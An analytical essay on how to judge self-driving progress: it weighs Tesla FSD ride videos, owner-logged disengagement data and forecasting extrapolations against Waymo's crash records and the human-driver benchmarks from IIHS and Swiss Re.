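Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a friend at what is now Waymo got him a demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was "very close".

Waymo's driverless service didn't open to the general public until about six years later, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix. Karpathy was already an AI researcher, but he could learn very little about rare failures from one short ride. He was right about where the technology was heading but underestimated how long it would take, and timing matters more for a forecast. He is now wary of all demonstrations, although he trusts those that visitors can interact with slightly more than those that a company has prepared.

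### Who films, and what stays out of the frame

Only people Tesla invited could ride in the first weeks, and they were disproportionately Tesla bulls and influencers, according to Fortune (2025). One of them was Dan Ives, an analyst who argued that Tesla's shares should be worth twice their price. Someone who has backed Tesla that strongly in public has a reason not to post a video of a bad trip.

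The guests showed some of the car's mistakes. One rider remarked that it was "on the wrong side of the double yellow lines", and most of the errors on Lee's list were already circulating online. But InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta In Detroit* reports that some Tesla fans hassled one filmmaker, Toni Ezero, for criticizing FSD. He filmed successive versions in downtown Detroit and was often impressed, though sometimes harsh.

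Editing can also make an interrupted drive look continuous. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD 12.3.3 Drive Without Intervention … Almost* (2024) discloses that its video has a brief cut around the point where the driver switched the software off and on again. A less scrupulous owner could make the same cut without disclosing it.

Viral clips distort the picture in the opposite direction. Ten clips of Teslas in the wrong lane could come from a hundred rides or a hundred thousand. They are useful evidence that this error can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

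The roads shown in a video are also selected. Tesla limited where early Robotaxi riders could go, and owners filming FSD can choose a drive they expect to go well or badly.

Even an honest, uncut video may show two empty front seats without showing a chase car behind or an employee at a distant desk. Lee worried about remote driving because a Tesla employee had posted a launch-day photograph that seemed to show a desk with a steering wheel. Remote drivers at Halo, a car-rental delivery company, drive at up to 25 miles per hour, which would be fast enough for many of the parking lots and left turns that had impressed him. If Tesla's staff were driving the cars this way, some of the good driving in his 78 videos would be human, but he had no evidence that they were.

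Viewers can be wrong even about which service they are watching. Lee removed a video from his list after a reader pointed out that some of his footage came from New York, where Tesla had no taxis. He told readers of Understanding AI that he had made the mistake because the title included the word "robotaxi" and the driver's seat was empty.

### Why a bad test drive proves more than a good one

Templeton's 2022 post gave FSD an F. He had filmed it on a 3.5-mile loop of ordinary suburban roads around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, and he eventually drove the loop a dozen times. The errors were different each time and several were serious, as he wrote in the Forbes review quoted in *Robocar Expert Rates $TSLA FSD with "F"*. Apart from the straight stretches, there was no part of the route that the software did not get wrong at least once. He compared it to a learner who runs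 red lights and swerves at obstacles until the examiner grabs the wheel. (He had friends at Waymo, but he also drove a Tesla and owned shares in both Tesla and Google.)

A dozen loops is only 42 miles, far less driving than Lee watched, but Templeton's verdict was better supported because a short drive can show that a car fails often but not that it fails rarely. For example, three serious errors in 30 miles would be enough to show that the true rate is no better than about one per 50 miles. Templeton says that the public is impressed by a car that makes one mistake in 100 miles, but that engineers would call it a terrible failure and would start to think it was doing all right at one very minor mistake in 100,000 miles.

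Templeton's F was a fair grade for the software of the time, but how well prototypes drove poorly predicted which companies would succeed. He wrote that Tesla wasn't in the same league as rivals including Waymo, Cruise and Argo. Argo closed later that year and General Motors ended Cruise's taxi programme in 2024, while Tesla now runs taxis with only passengers inside.

FSD has improved since then. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Blew Me Away. I Still Wouldn't Buy It*, Hogan (2025) describes renting a Model Y in November 2025 and letting the software drive about 145 of 150 miles, intervening only to park or for fun. In 2022, Templeton doubted that FSD could average more than a few dozen miles on challenging roads without doing something that would cause a ding. If it still failed once every 36 miles on average, it would have had a 2% chance of driving 145 miles without a failure. Hogan didn't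 drive Templeton's loop, so easier roads may explain some of the difference. By the rule of three, Hogan's drive alone shows only that the software was failing less than once every 48 miles or so.

### Comparing versions on the same roads

Personal test drives are much more informative when the driver repeats a route, because easier roads can't then explain an apparent improvement. CleanTechnica's *5 Summer Months Driving With Tesla Full Self Driving Supervised 12.3.6* (2024) reports that around Three Lakes, a small town in Wisconsin, a mistake almost always recurred in exactly the same place. For example, the car consistently turned into the shoulder lane when entering the town from the south. When errors are this repeatable, a few passes with the next version are enough to see whether Tesla has fixed them. CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* (2026), based on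 three months of driving in the same part of Wisconsin, calls version 14 "amazing" compared with version 12.

The errors in Templeton's car were intermittent, so he needed more passes to tell whether an update had fixed them. After one update, the car correctly handled a left-turn-only lane three times out of three, but it had failed there only occasionally before. If the old failure rate was one in four, a car that had not improved would pass three times in a row 42% of the time. It would take eleven passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

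He also suspected that Tesla had watched his video and corrected the faults it showed, since small updates do not normally fix such specific problems. He could not confirm this. If he was right, the improvement on his loop is very weak evidence of improvement on other roads.

Reviewers in 2026 have mostly reported on comfort and convenience, which a few days of driving can measure well. The Driven's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) v14 review*, from Australia, found version 14 smoother than version 13 over five days and much better at the start and end of a journey. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Bull Spends 4 Days In San Francisco Testing The Robotaxi* (2026) reports that on one trip the wait for a Tesla was 15 minutes, two to three times as long as for a Waymo or a Lyft, but the Tesla was much cheaper. Tesla's taxis in San Francisco have safety drivers, so these rides are little evidence of how the cars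 would drive without them.

Lee gives a reason not to treat a smooth ride as a sign of safety. Waymo researchers reported in 2022 that software trained only to imitate human drivers tends to do well in common situations and make mistakes in rare or dangerous ones. A car running such software would look excellent in ride videos but could still crash badly in a rare or dangerous situation.

### A sounder procedure

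Tesla has run a test with many of the right features as part of its case for approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports that trained safety drivers took FSD around fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025, completing 611 runs over about 14,200 miles. Tesla says it had not trained the software on these routes, which were full of difficult junctions and cyclists. It decided in advance that the car would fail at a traffic light, crosswalk or other listed road feature if the driver had to take over there to keep it safe or legal.

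The car passed 99% of about 233,000 such tests and failed 2,267, or about one every six miles. The true distance between takeovers may be longer, because one takeover at a junction might count as a failure for both the junction and its traffic light. The car failed at 846 traffic lights and 191 stop signs. Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical. Outsiders can't check that, because Tesla graded the runs itself and published only clips of drives without interventions.

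An independent group could produce better evidence by choosing its routes before a new software version came out and keeping some of them secret, so that engineers could not tune the software to them. Before filming, it would write down what counts as a minor, a serious and a dangerous error. It would then publish every run in full, including abandoned ones, with the software version and the location of any staff who could intervene. The people grading the footage should not know which version they are watching.

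Comparing two versions this way would take a lot of driving. Suppose the group drives a 20-mile loop 30 times with each version. That is 600 miles per version, or 40 hours at 15 miles per hour. If the old version makes a minor error every 30 miles, as in Lee's sample, it will make about 20 errors. If the new version makes five, it is almost certainly better. If it makes ten, the evidence is weaker, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. 600 miles would be far too few to measure crashes.

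## Evidence from interventions by human drivers

Drivers' logs of their takeovers cover far more miles than video footage does. The usual summary is miles per critical disengagement, the average distance between takeovers that prevent something dangerous or illegal.

People who forecast when Tesla will drive unsupervised most often extrapolate from the rate of driver interventions. Interventions are much more common than crashes, so a few thousand miles are enough to estimate a rough rate. They are also relevant because a driverless car has to operate without them. But the count depends on the driver as well as the software, and a change in either can look like progress.

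### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often a driver or the car itself ended self-driving mode. For years, these reports were the main public record covering several companies. Hetzner reports that Waymo averaged 17,311 miles per intervention in 2023, and that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a higher average over far fewer miles.

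California's reports were a poor guide to when Waymo would remove its drivers. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public eleven months after November 2019, the end of the period in which Pan and colleagues found a nearly flat rate. Extrapolating that rate would have suggested a long wait. The service opened in Arizona, and California's reports did not include Waymo's test miles there.

Companies also counted disengagements differently. The state required them to report those that followed a failure of the technology or that were needed for safety, but each company judged which ones qualified. A cautious company could report every time a test driver grabbed the wheel, while another could leave out a case if a simulation convinced it that the car would have handled the situation. Tesla was missing from the comparison because FSD is a Level 2 system, which the requirement doesn't cover.

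The disengagement reports are even less useful for judging Waymo's taxis today, because nobody is in the driver's seat to disengage the software. Specialists still sit at the wheel to test the software in new cities, where it has been used least, so their disengagement figures could worsen even as the taxi service improves.

### A record kept by Tesla owners

Tesla's case for European approval cites "disengagement rate improvements", but the study it points to is about driver fatigue and contains no disengagement figures. Outsiders therefore rely on the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez, one of the first FSD testers. Contributors log problems on the car's screen as they drive and upload them later, and the site recognises the top contributors every week, according to Hetzner. In 2026 Dominik Roth extracted the tracker's data for an analysis on his blog and found records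 from only 387 contributors. FSD had about 1.5 million monthly users by then.

The FSD Community Tracker has three grades of event, and the car's owner decides which one applies. A critical disengagement prevents an accident, a red light or stop sign violation, driving on the wrong side of the road, or some other unsafe act. A non-critical disengagement corrects something like being in the wrong lane or a lack of courtesy to other drivers. Light taps on the accelerator, turns of the scroll wheel and use of the turn signal count only as "interventions".

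The measured rate depends heavily on which grade of intervention is counted. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*, from 2024, compares a test by the firm AMCI with the tracker's data for version 12.5.1. AMCI's drivers intervened every 13 miles, while tracker contributors disengaged every 31 miles and had a critical disengagement every 174 miles.

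Roth's extraction gives these averages for recent versions, to which approximate dates are added here:

| Version | Date | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | April 2024 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% |
| 12.5 | September 2024 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% |
| 13.2 | January 2025 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% |
| 14.1 | October 2025 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% |
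| 14.2 | December 2025 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% |
| 14.3 | May 2026 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% |

Figures for single builds and earlier readings differ from these averages. Hetzner reported about 340 miles for version 13.2.9 in July 2025, and an earlier reading for 14.2 was about 800 city miles. Still, the share of logged drives with a critical disengagement fell from 38% in February 2022 to under 2% in May 2026, halving roughly once a year.

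### Musk's "exponential improvement"

Fortune (2024) reported that Musk said in October 2024 that FSD would "soon exceed 10,000 miles" between interventions, enough for an owner to go about a year without touching the wheel. The tracker's average for the version then in use was 273 miles. Tesla had also aimed to triple "miles between necessary interventions" with version 12.5.2, but it didn't publish the starting figure. Electrek found that the first 2,500 miles logged on that version had a critical disengagement every 35 miles, which was worse than the previous version.

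Three months after his prediction, Musk wrote of the tracker's data for version 13.2, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Highway miles per critical intervention had risen from 85 on the 12.5 builds to 724.

Any two points fit a straight line as well as they fit an exponential curve. When Hetzner checked the claim for Fortune, he found other problems. The figure for city driving, which is harder, had not quite doubled, from 21 miles to 40, while the highway figure had risen more than eightfold. The 85-mile average also included builds from before Tesla moved highway driving to its newer neural network. When only the builds after that change were counted, the improvement looked much more linear. The new version also ran only on cars with Tesla's latest computer.

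Martinez's figures of 21 and 40 city miles are far below the 129 and 217 that Roth later extracted for the same two versions. Later reports or different filters may explain the gap. The ratio between the versions differs much less, at 1.9 in Martinez's figures and 1.7 in Roth's, so the tracker seems more useful for comparing versions than for measuring how far any of them can go.

### Did version 14.2 get worse?

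Between October and December 2025, the tracker's average fell by more than 80%. Tesla's critics called this a collapse. Roth set out three possible explanations and looked for a way to test each.

Roth first checked whether a change in who was reporting could explain the drop. Version 14.1 went only to early-access users, whereas 14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars. If newcomers take over more readily, the average would drop even with identical software. Roth therefore removed everyone who had logged less than 50 miles. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point for any version, so he rejected the explanation.

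Filtering out drivers with under 50 miles does not separate invited testers from owners on a free trial, who could pass 50 miles within days. A difference of half a percentage point is large when failures are this rare. On version 14.1, 0.2% of drives had a critical disengagement without these light users, and 0.6% did with them. On 14.2, the figure is 1.1% either way. The failure rate therefore rose about fivefold from 14.1 to 14.2 in the filtered data, but less than twofold in the full data.

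Roth next checked whether the software had really declined by comparing the same testers' results across versions. Seventeen testers had usable figures for both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved. This is modest evidence that version 14 is better than version 13. The comparison can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1, because it combines them.

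His preferred explanation is that the 14.1 average came from a few unusually clean drives and was bound to fall as more data arrived. He cites its wide margin of error as confirmation, but the interval in his code is narrow, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, so it cannot be right for data from a small group of volunteers. Sparse data may still have inflated the 14.1 average, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if the 14.1 figure came from a single critical disengagement in 9,263 miles, a car with 14.2's failure rate would do that well only about 2% of the time.

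Roth also argues that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves", going from 99.8% to 98.9%. But this means the share of drives with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, which is the same fivefold rise in failures.

His tests do not establish the cause. The most likely cause seems to be a change in who was driving and where, because such changes can move the average a lot. In Roth's state figures, Texas has 2,524 miles per critical disengagement, California 345 and Oregon 80. The monthly data also vary widely while the software stays the same. The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 5% in June 2025 to 11% in August and fell back to 5% in September, although version 13.2.9 had been out since May and version 14 did not come out until October.

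Roth found one decline that he considers real. The share of drives with no disengagement of any grade fell from 83% on 14.2 to 65% on 14.3, mainly because build 14.3.2 brought back needless braking and navigation errors. Owners of that build would have had good reason to think their cars were getting worse, but critical disengagements, the measure that forecasters watch, did not become more common.

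### How one version moves the forecast

Fitting the doubling curve to the table's city column shows how much the result depends on version 14.1. The target is 30,000 city miles per critical disengagement, which Roth takes as roughly the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. Each fit weights all versions equally.

| Versions in the fit | Doubling time | Date of reaching 30,000 city miles |
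|---|---|---|
| 12.3 to 13.2 | 11 months | September 2031 |
| 12.3 to 14.1 | 3.4 months | September 2026 |
| All six | 6.3 months | June 2028 |
| All except 14.1 | 7.9 months | August 2029 |

The same method would have given a date of 2031 in January 2025. By October 2025, one new data point would have moved the date five years earlier, to September 2026. With the data up to May 2026, including or excluding version 14.1 changes the date by 14 months. The fit without 14.1 is also uncertain, because its doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 12 months, which puts the date between 2028 and 2031. The change from 14.2 to 14.3 implies a doubling time of 17 months, but two versions are too few to show that progress has slowed.

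Roth's own projection leaves out version 14.1, goes back to 2022 and gives the most recent versions the most weight. It has a doubling time of just under a year and reaches Waymo's level in about 2031. His code dates version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, about a year too early, but correcting this moves the result by only two months. His range of 2030 to 2033 is hard to reconcile with his statement that the 90% interval spans about two orders of magnitude by 2032, because a hundredfold gain takes more than six years at his doubling time.

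The target of 30,000 miles per intervention is also questionable, because Waymo averaged only 17,311 in 2023, when it had already been carrying the public without drivers for three years. Using 17,311 as the target would make the dates in the last two rows five or six months earlier. Waymo's figure also came from trained drivers following California's rules, so reaching the same number on a tracker kept by Tesla owners would not show that the cars were equally good.

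### One owner's record

*Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), an article from Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that Tesla highlighted on 10 August 2026 that FSD could drive more than 25,000 miles between interventions. If this is a fleet average, it is about 13 times the 1,950 miles that the tracker showed for version 14 in June.

The 25,000-mile figure is almost certainly one owner's unbroken run, not an average. On the same day, News18a's *Tesla Owner Sets New Record* (2026) reported that David Moss had become the first to drive 25,000 miles without intervening. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 100,000 Miles for One Owner* (2026) also describes Moss's 25,000 miles as unbroken.

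Moss, who sells lidar equipment, had already set a record the previous winter. He drove 12,961 miles without taking over between late November 2025 and mid-January 2026, according to Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US with Zero Tesla FSD* (2026). The run included a trip from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, that took two days and 20 hours. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents that trip as proof of the system's reliability. The streak ended when Moss had to take over on snowy roads for safety.

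Even for Moss's driving alone, one takeover in 12,961 miles is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 3,500 miles to one per 510,000.

A record is an even worse guide to everyone else's driving, because a fleet can produce a 25,000-mile record with a far lower average. If every car needed a takeover at random, once per 1,900 miles on average, a billion miles of driving would contain about 526,000 gaps between takeovers, and the longest would typically be about 25,000 miles. Tesla's fleet now covers a billion miles in 24 days. Real owners rarely drive 25,000 miles in a year, though, so Moss probably also had easier roads than most, or more patience.

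Moss's patience certainly helped him reach 20,000 miles, since a touch of the brake or steering wheel ends a streak. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports that he put up with massive potholes and confusion in parking lots. Tesla now encourages such patience with a live streak counter on the car's screen, which shows confetti at milestones. Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, worries that owners will hesitate to intervene because they want to protect their streaks, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. If he is right, the counter makes driving more dangerous while making the cars look more reliable.

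Another owner has driven 100,000 miles with FSD and 382 by hand. These figures don't show how often he took over, because he could have driven the 382 miles in ten long stretches or a thousand short ones. Basenor's figure of one disengagement every 262 miles wrongly counts each mile driven by hand as a separate disengagement.

### Why a takeover is not a crash averted

Most critical disengagements would not have ended in a crash. For example, running a red light at an empty junction is a critical error, but it doesn't cause a crash. To estimate a crash rate from the rate of takeovers, we need to know how often a crash would have followed if the driver had not taken over, and nobody has measured this for FSD.

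The estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on the proportion of critical errors that would lead to a crash. At 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, an unsupervised car would crash every 19,500 miles if one error in ten led to a crash, and every 195,000 miles if one in a hundred did. For the car to match Templeton's figure for human drivers, 500,000 miles per police-involved crash, no more than about one critical error in 256 could lead to a crash that serious.

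Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement to get about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. This ratio cannot supply the missing proportion because drivers were preventing crashes during those 5.3 million miles. It measures how rarely supervision fails, not how often the car would crash without it.

Attentive drivers hide the software's errors in several ways. They switch it off before a junction they distrust, so the tracker records no error there. They also choose where to use it. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manually driven miles in Teslas with modern safety features. Small local streets made up 4% of FSD miles and 11% of the manual miles. Drivers can also press the accelerator lightly to get a car that has hesitated moving before the delay becomes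 a hazard, and this doesn't count as a disengagement.

Other habits make the software look worse than it is. A driver who brakes early for a cyclist can't know whether the car was about to brake by itself. But drivers who come to trust the software may wait longer before stepping in, or stop noticing small errors, which would raise miles per disengagement without any change in the code.

An average can also hide a dangerous fault that persists. In July 2025, a Robotaxi had a near-accident with a train. Thirteen months later, an owner said that version 14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly driven into a train, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*. Between the two incidents, the tracker's average had risen several-fold. The tracker gives a near-collision with a train the same weight as a rolling stop at an empty junction,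 because it grades both as "critical".

### What Waymo's rate would be

A fair comparison needs the rate at which a human would take over from a Waymo if one were sitting in the driver's seat. Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to estimate it in January 2026 in AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*. (He says that he trusts Waymo and knows its co-chief executive well from graduate school.)

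For Tesla, Reeves used Moss's first streak, taking 13,000 miles per safety-critical intervention as a generous upper bound. For Waymo, he started from an estimate of roughly a million miles between crashes that were the car's fault. A human monitor would also have stepped in before some errors that ended harmlessly, for example because another driver swerved out of the way. Counting those near misses lowers Waymo's miles per intervention, but Reeves thought it would take "pretty weird assumptions" to get down to 100,000. By his estimates, Waymo was at least about eight times as reliable as Tesla.

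Reeves's figure of 100,000 miles allows for nine harmless errors per at-fault crash, which seems too few. People run red lights and drift out of their lanes far more often than they crash, and a monitor would count each such error as critical. Waymo's test drivers intervened once every 17,311 miles in 2023, though the software was older and the drivers may have had a lower threshold for taking over. The true figure for Waymo could therefore be well below 100,000 miles.

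This doesn't show that Tesla has caught up, because 13,000 miles was a record, far above its average. Dividing Waymo's 17,311 miles by the tracker's 1,950 gives a ratio of about nine, close to Reeves's. The ratio rises to about 20 with version 14.3's figure of 853 miles for city driving, which is closer to what Waymo does. Both ratios compare volunteers in 2026 with professionals in 2023, so they suggest that Tesla's software was still well behind in mid-2026 but don't establish by how much.

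## Evidence from Waymo's crash records

A Waymo taxi has no driver to take over, so its crash record shows how often the software lets harm happen, without any need to estimate how many crashes a supervisor prevented. Every quarter, Waymo publishes its crash results and rider-only mileage, along with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash figures include crashes that other people caused.

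| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's summary gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the crash counts. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies that human drivers would have had 58 and Waymo had three. The confidence intervals here use the exact Poisson method and treat the expected number of human crashes as certain, so they are somewhat too narrow.

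Three crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 31 million to one per 440 million. Even the worst of these is far better than the human rate. The count may still rise, because Waymo takes injury severity from the police report and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Six additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 84%.

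### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state police records of crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The 95% and 82% figures therefore don't measure Waymo's safety on the freeways it left in November.

The researchers count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that reports on its own cars measures the second rate, because it counts each crash against only its own cars' miles. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so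 comparing any single fleet with it would make the fleet look worse than it is.

Based on a federal estimate, Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in crashes causing any injury would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

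Waymo makes a bigger adjustment for location. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The resulting human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between its reported reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles therefore comes from the human benchmarks.

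Waymo's taxis also drive late at night, when people drive worst. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) says its fleet does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person. To correct for this, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (2026), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combined crash records with hourly traffic data. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. Compared with people driving in the same places at the same hours, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77% to 88%. The figure without the time-of-day correction is almost the same, so ignoring the time of day had not made Waymo's record look much better or worse.

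All these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers. An 82% reduction would still make Waymo safer than careful, sober drivers unless their injury crash rate is less than about a fifth of the average. It is less clear whether Waymo has reached a tenth of the human rate, the stricter standard some people would set. The best estimate for serious injuries is well below a tenth, but the uncertainty interval extends above it, and the rate for all injuries is 18% of the human rate.

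### An outside count

Waymo's staff did all of this work, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash in the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to the police.

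Until June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people often don't report far worse crashes. The researchers began with 1,692 records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control left 736. They judged 159 of these to be possibly worth reporting, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no driver. Each classification required two of the three authors to agree, and they counted doubtful cases against the companies.

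| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

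Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes known to have caused injury was 81% lower. The Austin figure looks bad, but it is based on only two crashes, so the true rate there could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected.

The 35% figure for San Francisco is low partly because Californian police records miss many crashes that only damage property, as Waymo (2025) warns in its release notes, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. In the IIHS data, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 75% below the human rate.

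That is still well short of the 90% Waymo now claims there, and the benchmark accounts for much of the gap. Without the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers is close to the IIHS rate in Phoenix (1.33 against 1.36 per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.69 against 1.75), but in San Francisco it is 4.6 against 1.3. The IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense streets its taxis use. Waymo's choice is better in principle, but it strongly affects the overall result because the Bay Area has 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of its expected injury crashes. Using the IIHS rate there, raised to allow for unreported injuries, lowers Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to 71%. Dropping the correction for unreported injuries everywhere as well would lower it to 57%, so the size of Waymo's advantage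 is debatable, though it clearly has one.

Empty taxis probably lower Waymo's injury rate, since they have nobody inside to hurt, but they don't explain most of the gap with human drivers. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Among the IIHS crashes, 45% of those with people in the Waymo caused an injury or an outcome of unknown severity, compared with 19% of those with an empty one. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, or 0.58 per million miles. The human rate for known injuries alone was 1.49. Airbag crashes are a useful check because airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

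Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't rely on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, weighted by zip code to match where the taxis drove. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo's cars are newer than most, which might explain some of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

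The IIHS and Swiss Re studies are not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage and on companies' own accounts of crashes, nearly all partly redacted. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because no federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it in enough detail. They ask NHTSA to require monthly mileage by place, mark one definitive record per crash, and state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving at impact. They say reading every report by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

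### Is Waymo still improving?

The percentages have changed little over the past year. The June 2025 figures in this table are from EVMagz, which did not give an any-injury figure, and the rest are from Waymo.

| Data to the end of | Rider-only miles | Serious injury | Airbag | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | −91% | −79% | – |
| September 2025 | 127 million | −90% | −82% | −81% |
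| December 2025 | 171 million | −92% | −83% | −82% |
| March 2026 | 221 million | −94% | −82% | −82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | −95% | −82% | −82% |

Each release includes all earlier miles, which can hide a recent change. Subtracting each release from the next isolates the newer driving. The next table leaves out Atlanta because Waymo added that city's whole history in the March 2026 release.

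| Period | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 127.2 million | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 0.31 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 million | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0.21 |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 million | 29 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.38 |
| April to June 2026 | 47.5 million | 25 | 0.53 | 13 | 0.27 |

The last three periods together had 82 injury crashes in 135.5 million miles, 18% below the earlier rate. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The rate of airbag crashes barely changed, with 39 in the first 127 million miles and 39 in the next 136 million.

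The serious-injury record looks more encouraging. Waymo's count was three in September 2025 and still three in June 2026, after another 144 million miles in which human drivers would have had about 28. The reduction relative to human drivers therefore rose from 90% to 95%. But the newest crashes are the most likely to still lack a police report, so this apparent improvement is provisional.

Under Duane's power law, the rise from 94 injury crashes at 127 million miles to 183 at 271 million across all five cities implies a slope of about 0.12. NIST's range for engineering programmes starts at 0.3, the value for barely effective ones. The margin of error on Waymo's slope runs from slightly below zero to about 0.3, so its record since 2025 does not rule out slow improvement, but these totals alone give no grounds for projecting a steep fall in the crash rate.

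Earlier data are a little more hopeful. In the IIHS count, Waymo's injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, while the human rate hardly moved. These rates come from only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024, but a fall that steep would be unusual by chance. Older figures are harder to compare. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.41 injury crashes per million miles up to October 2023. That is lower than today's 0.67, but it is based on three crashes in 7.1 million miles, and it predates October 2024, when Waymo began counting injuries that its crash reports mentioned without stating their severity.

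The 82% held steady because Waymo's injury crash rate and the human benchmark fell by similar proportions. In the four older cities, human drivers would have had an estimated 3.97 injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo drove up to September 2025, but only 3.42 on those it drove afterwards, largely because the Bay Area service spread beyond the densest parts of San Francisco. This suggests that Waymo's territory got easier, at least for human drivers, which is evidence against the explanation that better software offset harder territory. Waymo stressed in its June 2026 post that it had kept its safety performance while adding airports, a larger Bay Area and Atlanta.

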